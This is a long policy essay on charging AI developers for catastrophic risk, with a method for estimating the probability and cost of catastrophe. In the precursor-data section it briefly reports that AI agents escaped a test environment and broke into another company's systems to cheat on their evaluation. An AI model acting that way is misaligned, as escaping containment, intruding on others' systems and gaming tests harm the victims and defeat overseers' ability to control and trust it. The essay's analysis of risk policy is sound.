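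Nobody knows how many training runs would move elsewhere, since no government has yet charged developers for catastrophic risk. Virginia may provide some evidence about smaller taxes, because its lawmakers have approved what appears, according to Faivre and Cen, to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that rivalry between countries has slowed AI regulation so far, and note that American state legislators introduced 700 AI bills in 2024. They also expect countries to regulate accidents in their own interest, because most of the damage would be local. That is a good reason not to expect a race to the bottom over ordinary accidents, but it applies less to a pandemic, which would spread across borders.

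A country with many customers could charge for every model sold there, wherever the developer trained it. A company could avoid the charge only by giving up those customers. The charge would not reach a foreign laboratory that sells nothing in the country, or a model that anyone can download for free. Open models can also add to the danger indirectly. Weil imagines Meta releasing a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, which pushes OpenAI to rush out something harmful. No court would hold Meta responsible for that harm. A charge could cover it in principle, but someone would have to estimate Meta's share.

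Developers could also relocate to avoid damages or permit requirements. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries enforce one another's court judgments, but concedes that it may not be feasible. The risk of relocation is therefore a stronger argument for international agreement than for choosing any one of these policies over the others.

### Whether only rich companies could pay

Suppose a start-up with $1 billion in assets plans a run as dangerous as the $50 billion developer's. The start-up's expected uncovered remainder is 0.1% of $999 billion, or $999 million, compared with $950 million for the larger company. The charge would take almost all of the start-up's assets but less than 2% of the larger company's.

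The charge would be correct by the logic of the first section, because the two runs are equally dangerous. If the start-up's project were valuable enough, investors might provide the money. But the charge could leave fewer companies at the frontier, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that concentration creates dangers of its own. When many products rely on one model, a single flaw can affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer safety researchers would also have the deep access to advanced models that they need. Narayanan and Kapoor direct this argument at licences and export controls, but it would also apply to a charge that eliminated competitors.

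An exemption for less capable models would protect most small companies, but not one that trained a very dangerous model. The paperwork need not be a large burden, since even small firms already file tax returns. Faivre and Cen consider this an advantage of taxes over AI-specific rules, which may force a company to hire a new compliance team. They also list political capture among the limitations of taxation. Large developers would have the money and the motive to lobby for a formula that suited them.

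### The day-care experiment

A charge may also change how people think about what they are doing. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents arrived late, a teacher had to wait with their children. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. They removed the fine at the start of week 17. The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre each week.

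| Centres | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four that never had a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups roughly doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and could not rule out either. Parents may have stopped feeling guilty because they were now buying a service. Or, before the fine, they may have feared some unknown punishment, such as losing their child's place, and then concluded from the small fine that nothing worse would happen.

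The Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data, complaining that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers, according to a 2005 post on Econlib. By then the researchers had run another experiment in ten centres, changing the design partly at his suggestion, and this time the managers agreed that he could call them. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) reports that lateness again rose after the fine and rose further when the centres removed it, with the largest increase among the families who had been late most often at the start. The study is only modest reassurance because it seems never to have gone beyond a rough draft, as a commenter points out under *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024).

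### Whether companies would react like parents

The fine was small, and it was the same whether a parent came ten minutes or an hour late. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. A risk charge could run to hundreds of millions of dollars and would rise with the danger, so it is a poor match for the experiment.

Guilt also restrains companies less than it restrains parents, though employees may feel some. A token charge could therefore be worse than none if paying it made employees less reluctant to take risks. Suppose a developer's staff would insist on spending up to $200 million to avoid a risk they considered reckless. If paying a charge removed that reluctance entirely, a $50 million charge would make the company less careful, while a $950 million charge would make it more careful.

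Later laboratory work supports this distinction between people with moral motives and people without them. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid participants to accept a task, then let them abandon it and leave a partner with extra work. Requiring them to compensate the partner did not change average performance, but it made people who cared about others less likely to do the task and selfish people more likely to do it. When the money went to the experimenter instead, people who cared about others became more likely to do the task, because the payment no longer looked like a deal with the partner.

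That result favours a charge paid to the government over one paid to potential victims. But the charge may deter less if the money is spent on a good cause. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) found that people took less care to prevent accidents when they faced a fine that paid for socially useful purposes than when they faced damages of the same size. A developer whose charge funds safety research might likewise feel it has already done its part. These experiments tested individuals, though, and a board of directors may respond mostly to the size of the charge.

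The other explanation of the day-care result may apply more directly to companies. A developer that now fears emergency legislation or public outrage might take a fee as a sign that it will face nothing worse. An indemnity fee with a cap on liability would give it good reason to think so.

### Buying the right to endanger everyone

The moral objection is that exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent wrongs them, and that paying the government cannot put this right. Only the people in danger could give permission, and the eight billion people at risk have not done so. This objection would stand even if a charge made developers much safer.

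The philosopher Mark Migotti argues in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost* (2024) that penalties are not prices, and that the two are not equivalent in practice just because both attach costs to actions. A charge in advance applies to lawful activity, so it looks more like a price than a penalty. Faivre and Cen think that taxes may be a poor response to violations of rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Being put in mortal danger is arguably a more serious violation than either.

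Defenders of a charge can reply that governments already let people endanger others without individual consent, for example by driving. Elected governments decide which of those risks are acceptable, and that decision does not depend on drivers paying petrol duty. A developer would impose the same danger on everyone without a charge, so abolishing the charge would not protect anyone's rights. This reply is most convincing for small risks from activities that benefit most of the people they endanger. It is much less convincing for a noticeable chance of extinction, where a permit requirement or a ban addresses the objection better than any charge.

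The objection also gives a different answer to sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who would not let the state restrict developers because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. A developer that goes ahead because it thinks the danger is negligible is also acting on such a belief, and other people bear the risk if it is wrong. A law could respect both concerns by setting a charge for risks the government is prepared to tolerate, while stating that payment gives no right to proceed and no defence against later liability.

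## Estimating the probability of catastrophe

To charge a developer for a training run, a government has to estimate how much that run adds to the probability of catastrophe. Most published estimates are of the probability that AI as a whole will end in disaster. Even if a government accepted one of these estimates, it could not work out a developer's charge from it alone.

### From the whole industry to one training run

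Suppose experts agree that AI has a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 1% a year. If ten frontier training runs a year share that risk equally, each run carries a 0.1% risk, and the $50 billion developer in the earlier examples would owe $950 million per run. If a hundred runs share it, each carries a 0.01% risk, and the developer would owe $95 million per run. The charge per run could therefore change tenfold depending on whether a modest update to an existing model counts as a run.

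An equal share is also only an average. The right figure for a charge is the difference that one particular run makes,

*Δp = P(catastrophe if the run goes ahead) − P(catastrophe if it does not)*

The risk added by one training run is hard to estimate when several firms are competing. For example, five developers close to the same dangerous capability might have a combined 0.5% chance of causing the loss. If the danger is that each developer might lose control of its own model, cancelling one run removes a fifth of the risk, or 0.1 percentage points, whatever the other companies do.

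But the danger may come from the capability becoming widely available, because whoever builds it first shows everyone else how. Cancelling one run then doesn't reduce the risk, since the other four developers will build the capability anyway. Each company can truthfully claim that its own run adds no risk, and the government collects nothing even though the expected loss is $5 billion.

The government should reject this defence from companies that all face the same charge. It can compare a world with all five runs to a world with none, and divide the 0.5% among the five runs. The defence is stronger when the rival is in a country that charges nothing, because the charge cannot stop that rival's run.

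### Whether the first developer should pay more

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sammet and Wale proposed taxing large training runs based on the amount of data and the number of parameters. A reader objected that AI differs from carbon emissions, where a thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one. The reader argued that the first company to train a new generation of models advances the whole field, while a company that later trains something similar adds less risk. The reader suggested a levy based on how a model compares with the best existing one, but thought an international permit would be more feasible than any tax.

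In the example, suppose 0.4 percentage points of the 0.5% come from showing that the capability is possible, and each of the five models adds 0.02 points through its own chance of escaping. The first developer would then pay $3.99 billion and each follower $190 million, compared with $950 million each under an equal split. The total is $4.75 billion either way, but a company would save $3.8 billion by arriving second, which would weaken the incentive to race.

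This has practical problems. Trout's fee is due before training, when nobody knows who will finish first, and two companies that finish a week apart would get very different bills. A follower's model may also be more dangerous than the first, if it has weaker safeguards or anyone can download it. Every developer should pay for the danger of its own model, and the first should pay more for advancing the frontier. Basing the frontier charge on how far a planned model exceeds existing ones would avoid having to guess who will finish first.

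### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the latest results, which were collected in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. In one question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

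These answers show that worry about catastrophe is common among people who know the technology, but they are a poor basis for a charge. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and heard back from about 10%. If the other 90% had given an average of 5%, the mean would have been 6.3% instead of 18.3%. Portfolio also reports that the sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

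*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an extreme example of selection. It put an adapted version of the question to people attending a Harvard talk on the subject, and their median answer before the talk was about 50%. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

The wording of the questions may also affect the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the extinction question produced similar medians in 2023: three of 5% and one of 10%. This addresses the concern that a particular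 phrase skewed the results, but not Dietterich's objection, because all four versions ask about extinction or something like it.

Wording affects the survey's other results. In the latest round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would be a poor basis for a charge, because it covers all future AI, whoever builds it, and leaves out disasters that cost $1 trillion without crippling humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a more suitable design. It asked 272 experts how likely each risk was to cause various levels of harm over five years, in two scenarios. An agency could multiply probabilities like these by the cost of each level of harm and add up the results. But some of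 the experts had nominated themselves or been nominated by colleagues, and their answers still covered the whole industry.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI, then measures their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. One advantage over an opinion survey is that this method eventually reveals which people are often wrong about the near future.

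In 2022 FRI ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, debated threats to humanity for several months. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. FRI paid participants for persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts, yet the two groups' estimates barely converged.

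The superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions about politics and economics whose answers were known within a year or two, so those records give limited support to their estimates of extinction risk. They also expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected 2030. AI systems did it in July 2025. The experts' forecast was closer, but accuracy about the speed of progress does not show that they are right about extinction.

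FRI's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked a question much more relevant to setting a charge. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With controls on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the median fell back to 0.4%.

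At the earlier figure of $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths would cost $1 trillion, so the estimated rise of 1.2 percentage points in probability has an expected cost of $12 billion a year. The safeguards would remove $11 billion of that. An agency would still have to divide the expected cost among developers. Charging developers would also not be enough, because the companies that sell DNA would do some of the screening.

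### Estimates from people who build the systems

Some of the highest estimates come from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems act on human values, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly", according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50%.

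Nanda and Irving gave their estimates to Palisade Research, a nonprofit that filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI companies and has published 12 of the interviews. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Safety staff are heavily over-represented.

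It is hard to tell which way their employers' interests would bias such estimates. A high estimate can make a product sound powerful, and another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. But no charge depends on these estimates. If each percentage point cost their employers billions, the public estimates would probably fall, for the same reasons that developers' answers were a problem in Trout's survey.

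Companies' official documents are little help in estimating the probability. In a draft prospectus for its share sale, seen by Reuters and cited by Common Dreams, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus so that shareholders cannot sue them later, and they rarely attach probabilities. The warning would still make it awkward for Anthropic to claim that its charge should be zero.

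### Models that divide a disaster into steps

Another approach is to estimate each step on the way to a disaster and multiply the results. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks this way. They divided each attack into stages. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, then estimated how the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage would change as AI systems scored higher on two tests of hacking skill. The researchers repeatedly drew random values from these estimates to see how uncertain the total was.

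The method suits a charge because its inputs include a particular system's test scores. A developer can also see which step a safeguard affects. Suppose an agency makes these estimates for one training run:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| The model gains a dangerous capability | 20% |
| Someone gets past its safeguards | 10% |
| They attempt a major attack | 10% |
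| The attack succeeds | 10% |
| Losses reach $1 trillion | 50% |

The product is 1 in 10,000, which makes the charge $95 million. If a new safeguard cut the second figure to 5%, the charge would fall to $47.5 million.

Small errors can compound, however. If every figure in the table is half its true value, the probability is really 32 times higher and the charge should be about $3 billion. If every figure is twice its true value, the charge should be about $3 million. Errors in different steps will often cancel out, but they won't if the same mistaken assumption, such as too much faith in human monitoring, affects every step.

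A step-by-step model also covers only the disasters its builders thought of. If they missed the most likely one, adding up the model's scenarios gives a total probability that is too low.

### The dispute over pathogen research

Virologists have also argued about how likely their own work is to cause a catastrophe. In 2011 two teams, one of them led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic. As with AI, a small number of skilled people could endanger the whole world, and there had been too few such accidents to show how likely one was.

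In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working with a highly transmissible flu strain had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic. American records showed about a 0.2% chance per year that someone would catch an infection in a high-security laboratory. They multiplied this by the chance that one infection with such a strain would spread widely, which they put at between 5% and 60%.

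Fouchier replied in 2015 with a calculation for his own laboratory. He lowered the estimated risk at each step to account for the laboratory's extra precautions, such as vaccinating staff, and arrived at about one pandemic in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that this is more than twice the age of the universe.

For a $1 trillion loss, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would justify an annual charge of $100 million to $1 billion, while Fouchier's would justify a charge of $30. Most of the gap arises because Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of similar laboratories, while Fouchier gave one laboratory credit for its own safeguards. Fouchier had a fair point that better precautions should count, and a risk-priced fee depends on the same idea. But he multiplied the reductions from several precautions together as if they failed independently, when precautions often fail for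 a shared reason, such as a tired or careless worker. An agency should therefore be wary when a developer arrives at a near-zero probability by multiplying the effects of many safeguards.

A US government study had estimated the risks of this research in numbers but described the benefits only in words, so officials could not compare them. In 2017, *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, proposed adding the expected cost to the public to the cost of each grant. That figure could come from an insurer, an independent assessment or both. A funding body would then only have to decide whether the work was worth its full price, and would have a reason to prefer safer ways of answering the same question.

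That is close to Trout's plan for AI, and it has the same weakness. Somebody would have to choose a number between $30 and $1 billion. The virologists at least had records of laboratory infections as evidence in their dispute.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 can serve as precursor data

Nuclear disasters are rare, so regulators estimate their likelihood by studying smaller failures. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to analyse incidents that could have damaged a reactor core. If a pump fails, for example, analysts take that failure as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. They call the incident a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million. Adding up these chances over many years gives an estimate of how often serious accidents should occur, even if none has occurred.

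SMARTmania reports that in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into another company's systems, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them and cheat on it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

An agency could treat these incidents as precursors. Suppose four occur in a year, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of growing into a trillion-dollar disaster. The industry's risk for the year would be 0.04%, and its charges would total about $380 million if the companies responsible could each pay $50 billion. If the chance was 1 in 100, the risk would be about 4% and the charges about $38 billion. The incidents are easy to count, but the chance of one growing into a disaster is a guess. Analysts at a nuclear plant know which safeguards remained and can test how often each one fails, but there is no agreed list of what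 kept the 2026 incidents from becoming catastrophes. Weil would ask a jury to make a similar judgment, though only after someone had been hurt.

AI systems also change faster than reactors. A reactor runs for decades, so its old failures remain informative, but a developer may replace a model before anyone finishes analysing an incident that involved it. The public learned of several incidents because companies chose to disclose them, and charging companies for each disclosure would discourage further ones. The law could set a lower charge for incidents that developers report themselves and a much higher one for those that inspectors discover.

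The incidents are more useful for correcting the probabilities of individual steps in a risk model. An agency that had put the chance of agents leaving a test environment at 1 in 1,000 would now have to raise it. The agency still would not know how likely the later steps are, but the charge would rise in proportion.

### What insurers know

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they ought to be more careful than survey respondents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews how well insurers have priced catastrophes. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a stake in the answer, but his review includes insurers' failures.

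Nuclear power is his best example. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. The main official estimate, from 1975, was once in 20,000. A 1992 study of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. The comparison may make the insurers look more accurate than they were, though, because the 1981 study came after Three Mile Island and the official estimate came before it.

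Insurers did much worse with risks they had not considered. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers coped fairly well with the coronavirus pandemic because their models included pandemics, but business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger competently if they recognize it, even with little data.

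This is a reason to show them dangers before they happen. The US Treasury already does so for terrorism, and Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want a similar exercise for AI. Each year the Treasury writes a detailed attack scenario and asks insurers to estimate their total losses and how much they, other insurers and the government would each pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and disable a large cloud provider with malicious software. The instructions specify the coordinates of the crash and how long the cloud service stays down.

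Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. More than 700 companies may have taken part that year, compared with 57 in the scenario exercises that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, ran in 2023. The whole federal terrorism insurance program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, so an AI version would cost little compared with a single risk charge.

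But the exercise estimates the size of a loss and assumes that the event happens. It could therefore improve the estimate of *H* in the formula, though not of *p*. Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting would give less weight to the least plausible disasters, but this is true only if someone also asks the insurers how plausible each one is. The Treasury could add that question, or ask what insurers would charge for cover. They might have little relevant experience, but their answers would at least be independent of the developers.

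The authors admit that AI disasters might trigger one another and spread across the world, making them much harder to model than a single attack. But they argue that a pandemic or power failure does similar damage whether or not AI caused it, and that insuring against terrorism also looked hopeless in autumn 2001.

### Catastrophe bonds and the safety index

Investors could put a price on the risk where insurers will not. A catastrophe bond is a loan that the investor loses if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them an annual coupon, much like an insurance premium. If an agreed event occurred, such as a court judgment or an AI system seizing resources on its own, some or all of the money would go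 towards paying for the damage.

Each developer's coupon would combine a base rate with a surcharge based on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", a safety rating from independent assessors, so safer developers would pay less. The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand an additional four to six times that amount because the risk is new and uncertain, making the coupon 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

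To infer a probability from the coupon, a regulator would need to know how much of the coupon rewards investors for uncertainty. If that reward is five times the expected loss, a 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 2%. If it is only twice the expected loss, the same coupon implies 4%. The reward would probably be large because an AI disaster would also hurt investors' other holdings. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, which might make it easier to infer the probability from the price.

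A $500 million bond also pays out in full for a disaster that costs $500 million, which is much more likely than one that costs $1 trillion. Its price would therefore be useful mainly for estimating the risk in the bottom layer of losses, which developers and insurers can already pay for.

The bond's price contains almost no information about the probability of the worst disasters. Suppose investors see a 2% annual chance of a disaster that wipes out the bond but leaves the economy working. Ignoring interest and any extra reward for risk, they need a coupon of 2.04% to break even. If they also see a 5% annual chance of extinction, the total chance of disaster more than triples, but the break-even coupon rises only to 2.15%. This is because extinction would cause them to lose their money whether they had bought the bond or kept cash.

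The same problem arises if people survive but markets collapse. An investor cannot collect on a bet against technology shares if the exchange has closed and the government has stopped paying its debts. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds, this might show that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. But investors also avoid products they don't understand, and a successful sale would not show that the chance of extinction was low.

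Even without the bond, the safety index could help an agency decide which developers should pay more than others, while a panel or a risk model supplied the overall level.

### One fee under different probabilities

The table shows what the $50 billion developer would owe for a single run that might cause a $1 trillion loss. The last column shows how much it would save with a safeguard that halved the risk, including the reduction in its own expected loss.

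| Probability from the run | Charge | Saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $950,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $9.5 million | $5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $95 million | $50 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $950 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 100 | $9.5 billion | $5 billion |

Some decisions don't require a precise estimate, even when the possible charges differ by a factor of 10,000. If the safeguard costs $100 million, the developer will buy it whenever the estimate is above 1 in 5,000. Estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 therefore lead to the same choice, although the difference would matter a great deal to whether the run went ahead at all.

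If five experts on an agency's panel each gave a different answer from the table, the mean would be about 1 in 450 and the charge would be $2.1 billion. Using the median, 1 in 10,000, would reduce the charge to $95 million, a factor of 22. The choice matters less for the AI Impacts survey, where the mean of 18.3% is less than twice the median, because percentages that large can't differ by so many factors of ten.

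If the five experts are equally likely to be right, the average is the correct figure for an expected loss. A median ignores the size of the most worried expert's estimate, which for catastrophes accounts for most of the expected loss. But the average depends almost entirely on her estimate. If she left the panel, the charge would fall from $2.1 billion to $264 million. If she raised her estimate from 1% to 10%, it would rise to $19.2 billion. The Bayesian Truth Serum might discourage her from exaggerating, but it would not show whether she was right.

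As a compromise, the agency could drop the highest and lowest answers and average the rest, which gives a charge of about $352 million. No single alarmist or lobbyist could then move the charge very far. But the charge would be too low if the most worried expert is right, so the agency should require her to explain her reasoning and ask the others to respond before they all answer again.

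## Putting a sum on a loss that nobody could repay

Most of the examples so far have used a loss of $1 trillion. Human extinction would be far worse, and a government that wants to charge for that risk needs a value for *H*. The usual starting point is the figure regulators already use to decide how much a safety rule may cost per life saved.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that should save one life among them. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* gives the example of 10,000 people who each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so that on average one of them will die. If each would pay $900 to remove the risk, the value of a statistical life is 10,000 times $900, or $9 million.

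Economists usually infer the figure from choices people make, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay, but the results vary. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) cites a study of airbags and used car prices that found a value of $9 million to $11 million, and a study of soldiers' re-enlistment bonuses that found $3 million to $4 million.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes grow. Economists often use a round $10 million instead, as in Weil's extinction example.

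### When the charge becomes a ban

The lives of 340 million Americans, valued at $14.2 million each, total about $4.8 quadrillion. Since nobody would be left to collect from the developer afterward, the charge in advance is the full expected harm, *p × H*.

| Chance that one training run causes extinction | Charge | Charge per American |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $4.8 billion | $14.20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $483 billion | $1,420 |
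| 1 in 100 | $48 trillion | $142,000 |

The $50 billion developer could pay $4.8 billion, but the charge would exceed everything it owns at any risk above about 1 in 97,000. For a developer worth $1 trillion, the limit is about 1 in 4,800. In practice, the charge stops a training run at a lower risk than that, because a developer will cancel a run that costs more than it is worth. If the run is worth $3 billion, the charge amounts to a ban at any risk above 1 in 1.6 million.

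Many AI researchers think the danger is much greater. The median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey was 10%. If all of that were extinction risk, spread equally over a thousand training runs, each run would carry a 1 in 10,000 risk and its developer would owe $483 billion. A government that believed this should probably ban the runs openly instead of sending bills that no company can pay.

But it should first count the lives AI might save, valuing each at the same rate. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 340 million people is an expected loss of 34,000 lives. By this arithmetic, the training run would be worth the risk if it led to medicines that saved more than 34,000 Americans.

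### What the figure leaves out

The value of a statistical life is estimated from choices about small risks, and it makes most sense for those risks. People might well pay $14.20 to avoid a one in a million chance of death, but they could not all pay $142,000 to avoid a one in 100 chance, because that is more than a year and a half of US economic output per person.

Martin and Pindyck expect people to value avoiding a large risk of death much more than the standard figure implies. They also warn that adding the figure up across a population gives unreasonable totals, which can easily exceed the present value of 40 years of a country's GDP. The $4.8 quadrillion is about 155 years of American output at today's level. It is best understood as a rate for small risks, meaningful only when multiplied by a small probability.

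The total also leaves out everyone abroad. At the American rate, eight billion lives come to about $114 quadrillion, and a one in a million risk would cost $114 billion. A lower rate for poorer countries would reduce this, because people with less money will pay less for safety. Within the US, however, agencies use the same value for rich and poor. Sunstein (2023) explains in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* that critics object to this because it can make poor people pay more for safety than they want to. If the US counted only its own citizens, it wouldn't have to choose a rate for other countries, but it would be charging for only about 4% of the deaths.

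Losses to future generations are even harder to price. If the government counted all the people who might ever live, almost any risk would justify almost any charge. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this reasoning "overshoots" because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations count for nothing. The government likewise has no need to count them when the charge is already unaffordable at a risk of 1 in 10,000.

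No payment can compensate the dead, but a charge for extinction is only meant to deter. The value of a statistical life suits that purpose fairly well, because it measures how people trade money against the risk of death. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* recommends that agencies also use it to set penalties when they want companies to reduce that risk.

### The dismal theorem

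The expected loss from a training run depends on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows. Suppose a run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, and that each further tenfold increase is ten times less likely. Every step adds $1 billion to the expected loss, so the total depends on the largest loss included. If each step were a hundred times less likely than the last, the total would stay below $1.12 billion however many steps were included.

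A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman (2008) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fat tails are almost unavoidable when people know little about a possible catastrophe. Suppose scientists know that outcomes follow a bell curve but have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. The true width might be much greater than their estimate. Once they allow for this, the probability they assign to extreme outcomes is much higher than on an ordinary bell curve.

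An extra dollar matters more to people who have almost nothing left. In Weitzman's model, its value rises exponentially with the scale of the disaster, while the probability of the disaster falls only as a power of its scale. The product of the two grows without limit, however many observations scientists have.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumed a minimum level of consumption below which civilization dies. He tied it to a number, *λ*, which is the value of civilization's survival, measured like the value of a statistical life as a multiple of yearly consumption per person. With a common assumption about risk aversion, the minimum is *1/(1 + λ)* of today's consumption, or about 1% if *λ* is 100 and 0.1% if it is 1,000. The dismal theorem is then

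*E[M | λ] → ∞ as λ → ∞*

where *M* is the value of an extra unit of consumption in the future compared with one today, and *E* denotes its expected value. The amount worth giving up now to guard against catastrophe therefore depends on *λ*, which nobody knows how to measure.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, considered these assumptions too strong. If losing all consumption were infinitely bad, society would have to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid no matter how unlikely it was to hit the Earth. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) suggests treating such an outcome as extremely but not infinitely bad. Using the value of a statistical life does this, because each death counts once, at a finite price. In the example above, only four steps fit below the $4.8 quadrillion total, so the expected loss is about $4 billion.

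Nordhaus also worked out how fat the tail has to be. In his simplified version, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is unbounded only if

*α ≥ 1 + k*

where *α* measures aversion to risk and *k* measures how quickly deep falls in consumption become unlikely. He estimated *k* from economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4 for the whole sample and 2.36 for falls in output of more than 70%. With a *k* of 3, he notes, *α* would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

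This evidence is weaker than it looks. With the estimate for the worst disasters, an *α* of 3.36 would be enough, which is within the range of 2 to 5 that Martin and Pindyck report is common in finance and macroeconomics. Also, none of the 188 countries experienced anything close to extinction.

Nordhaus's more useful point is that an enormous expected loss should not affect spending if no policy can reduce it, as with an asteroid too large to deflect. But this doesn't help an AI developer much, because a government can prevent the danger from a training run by stopping the run.

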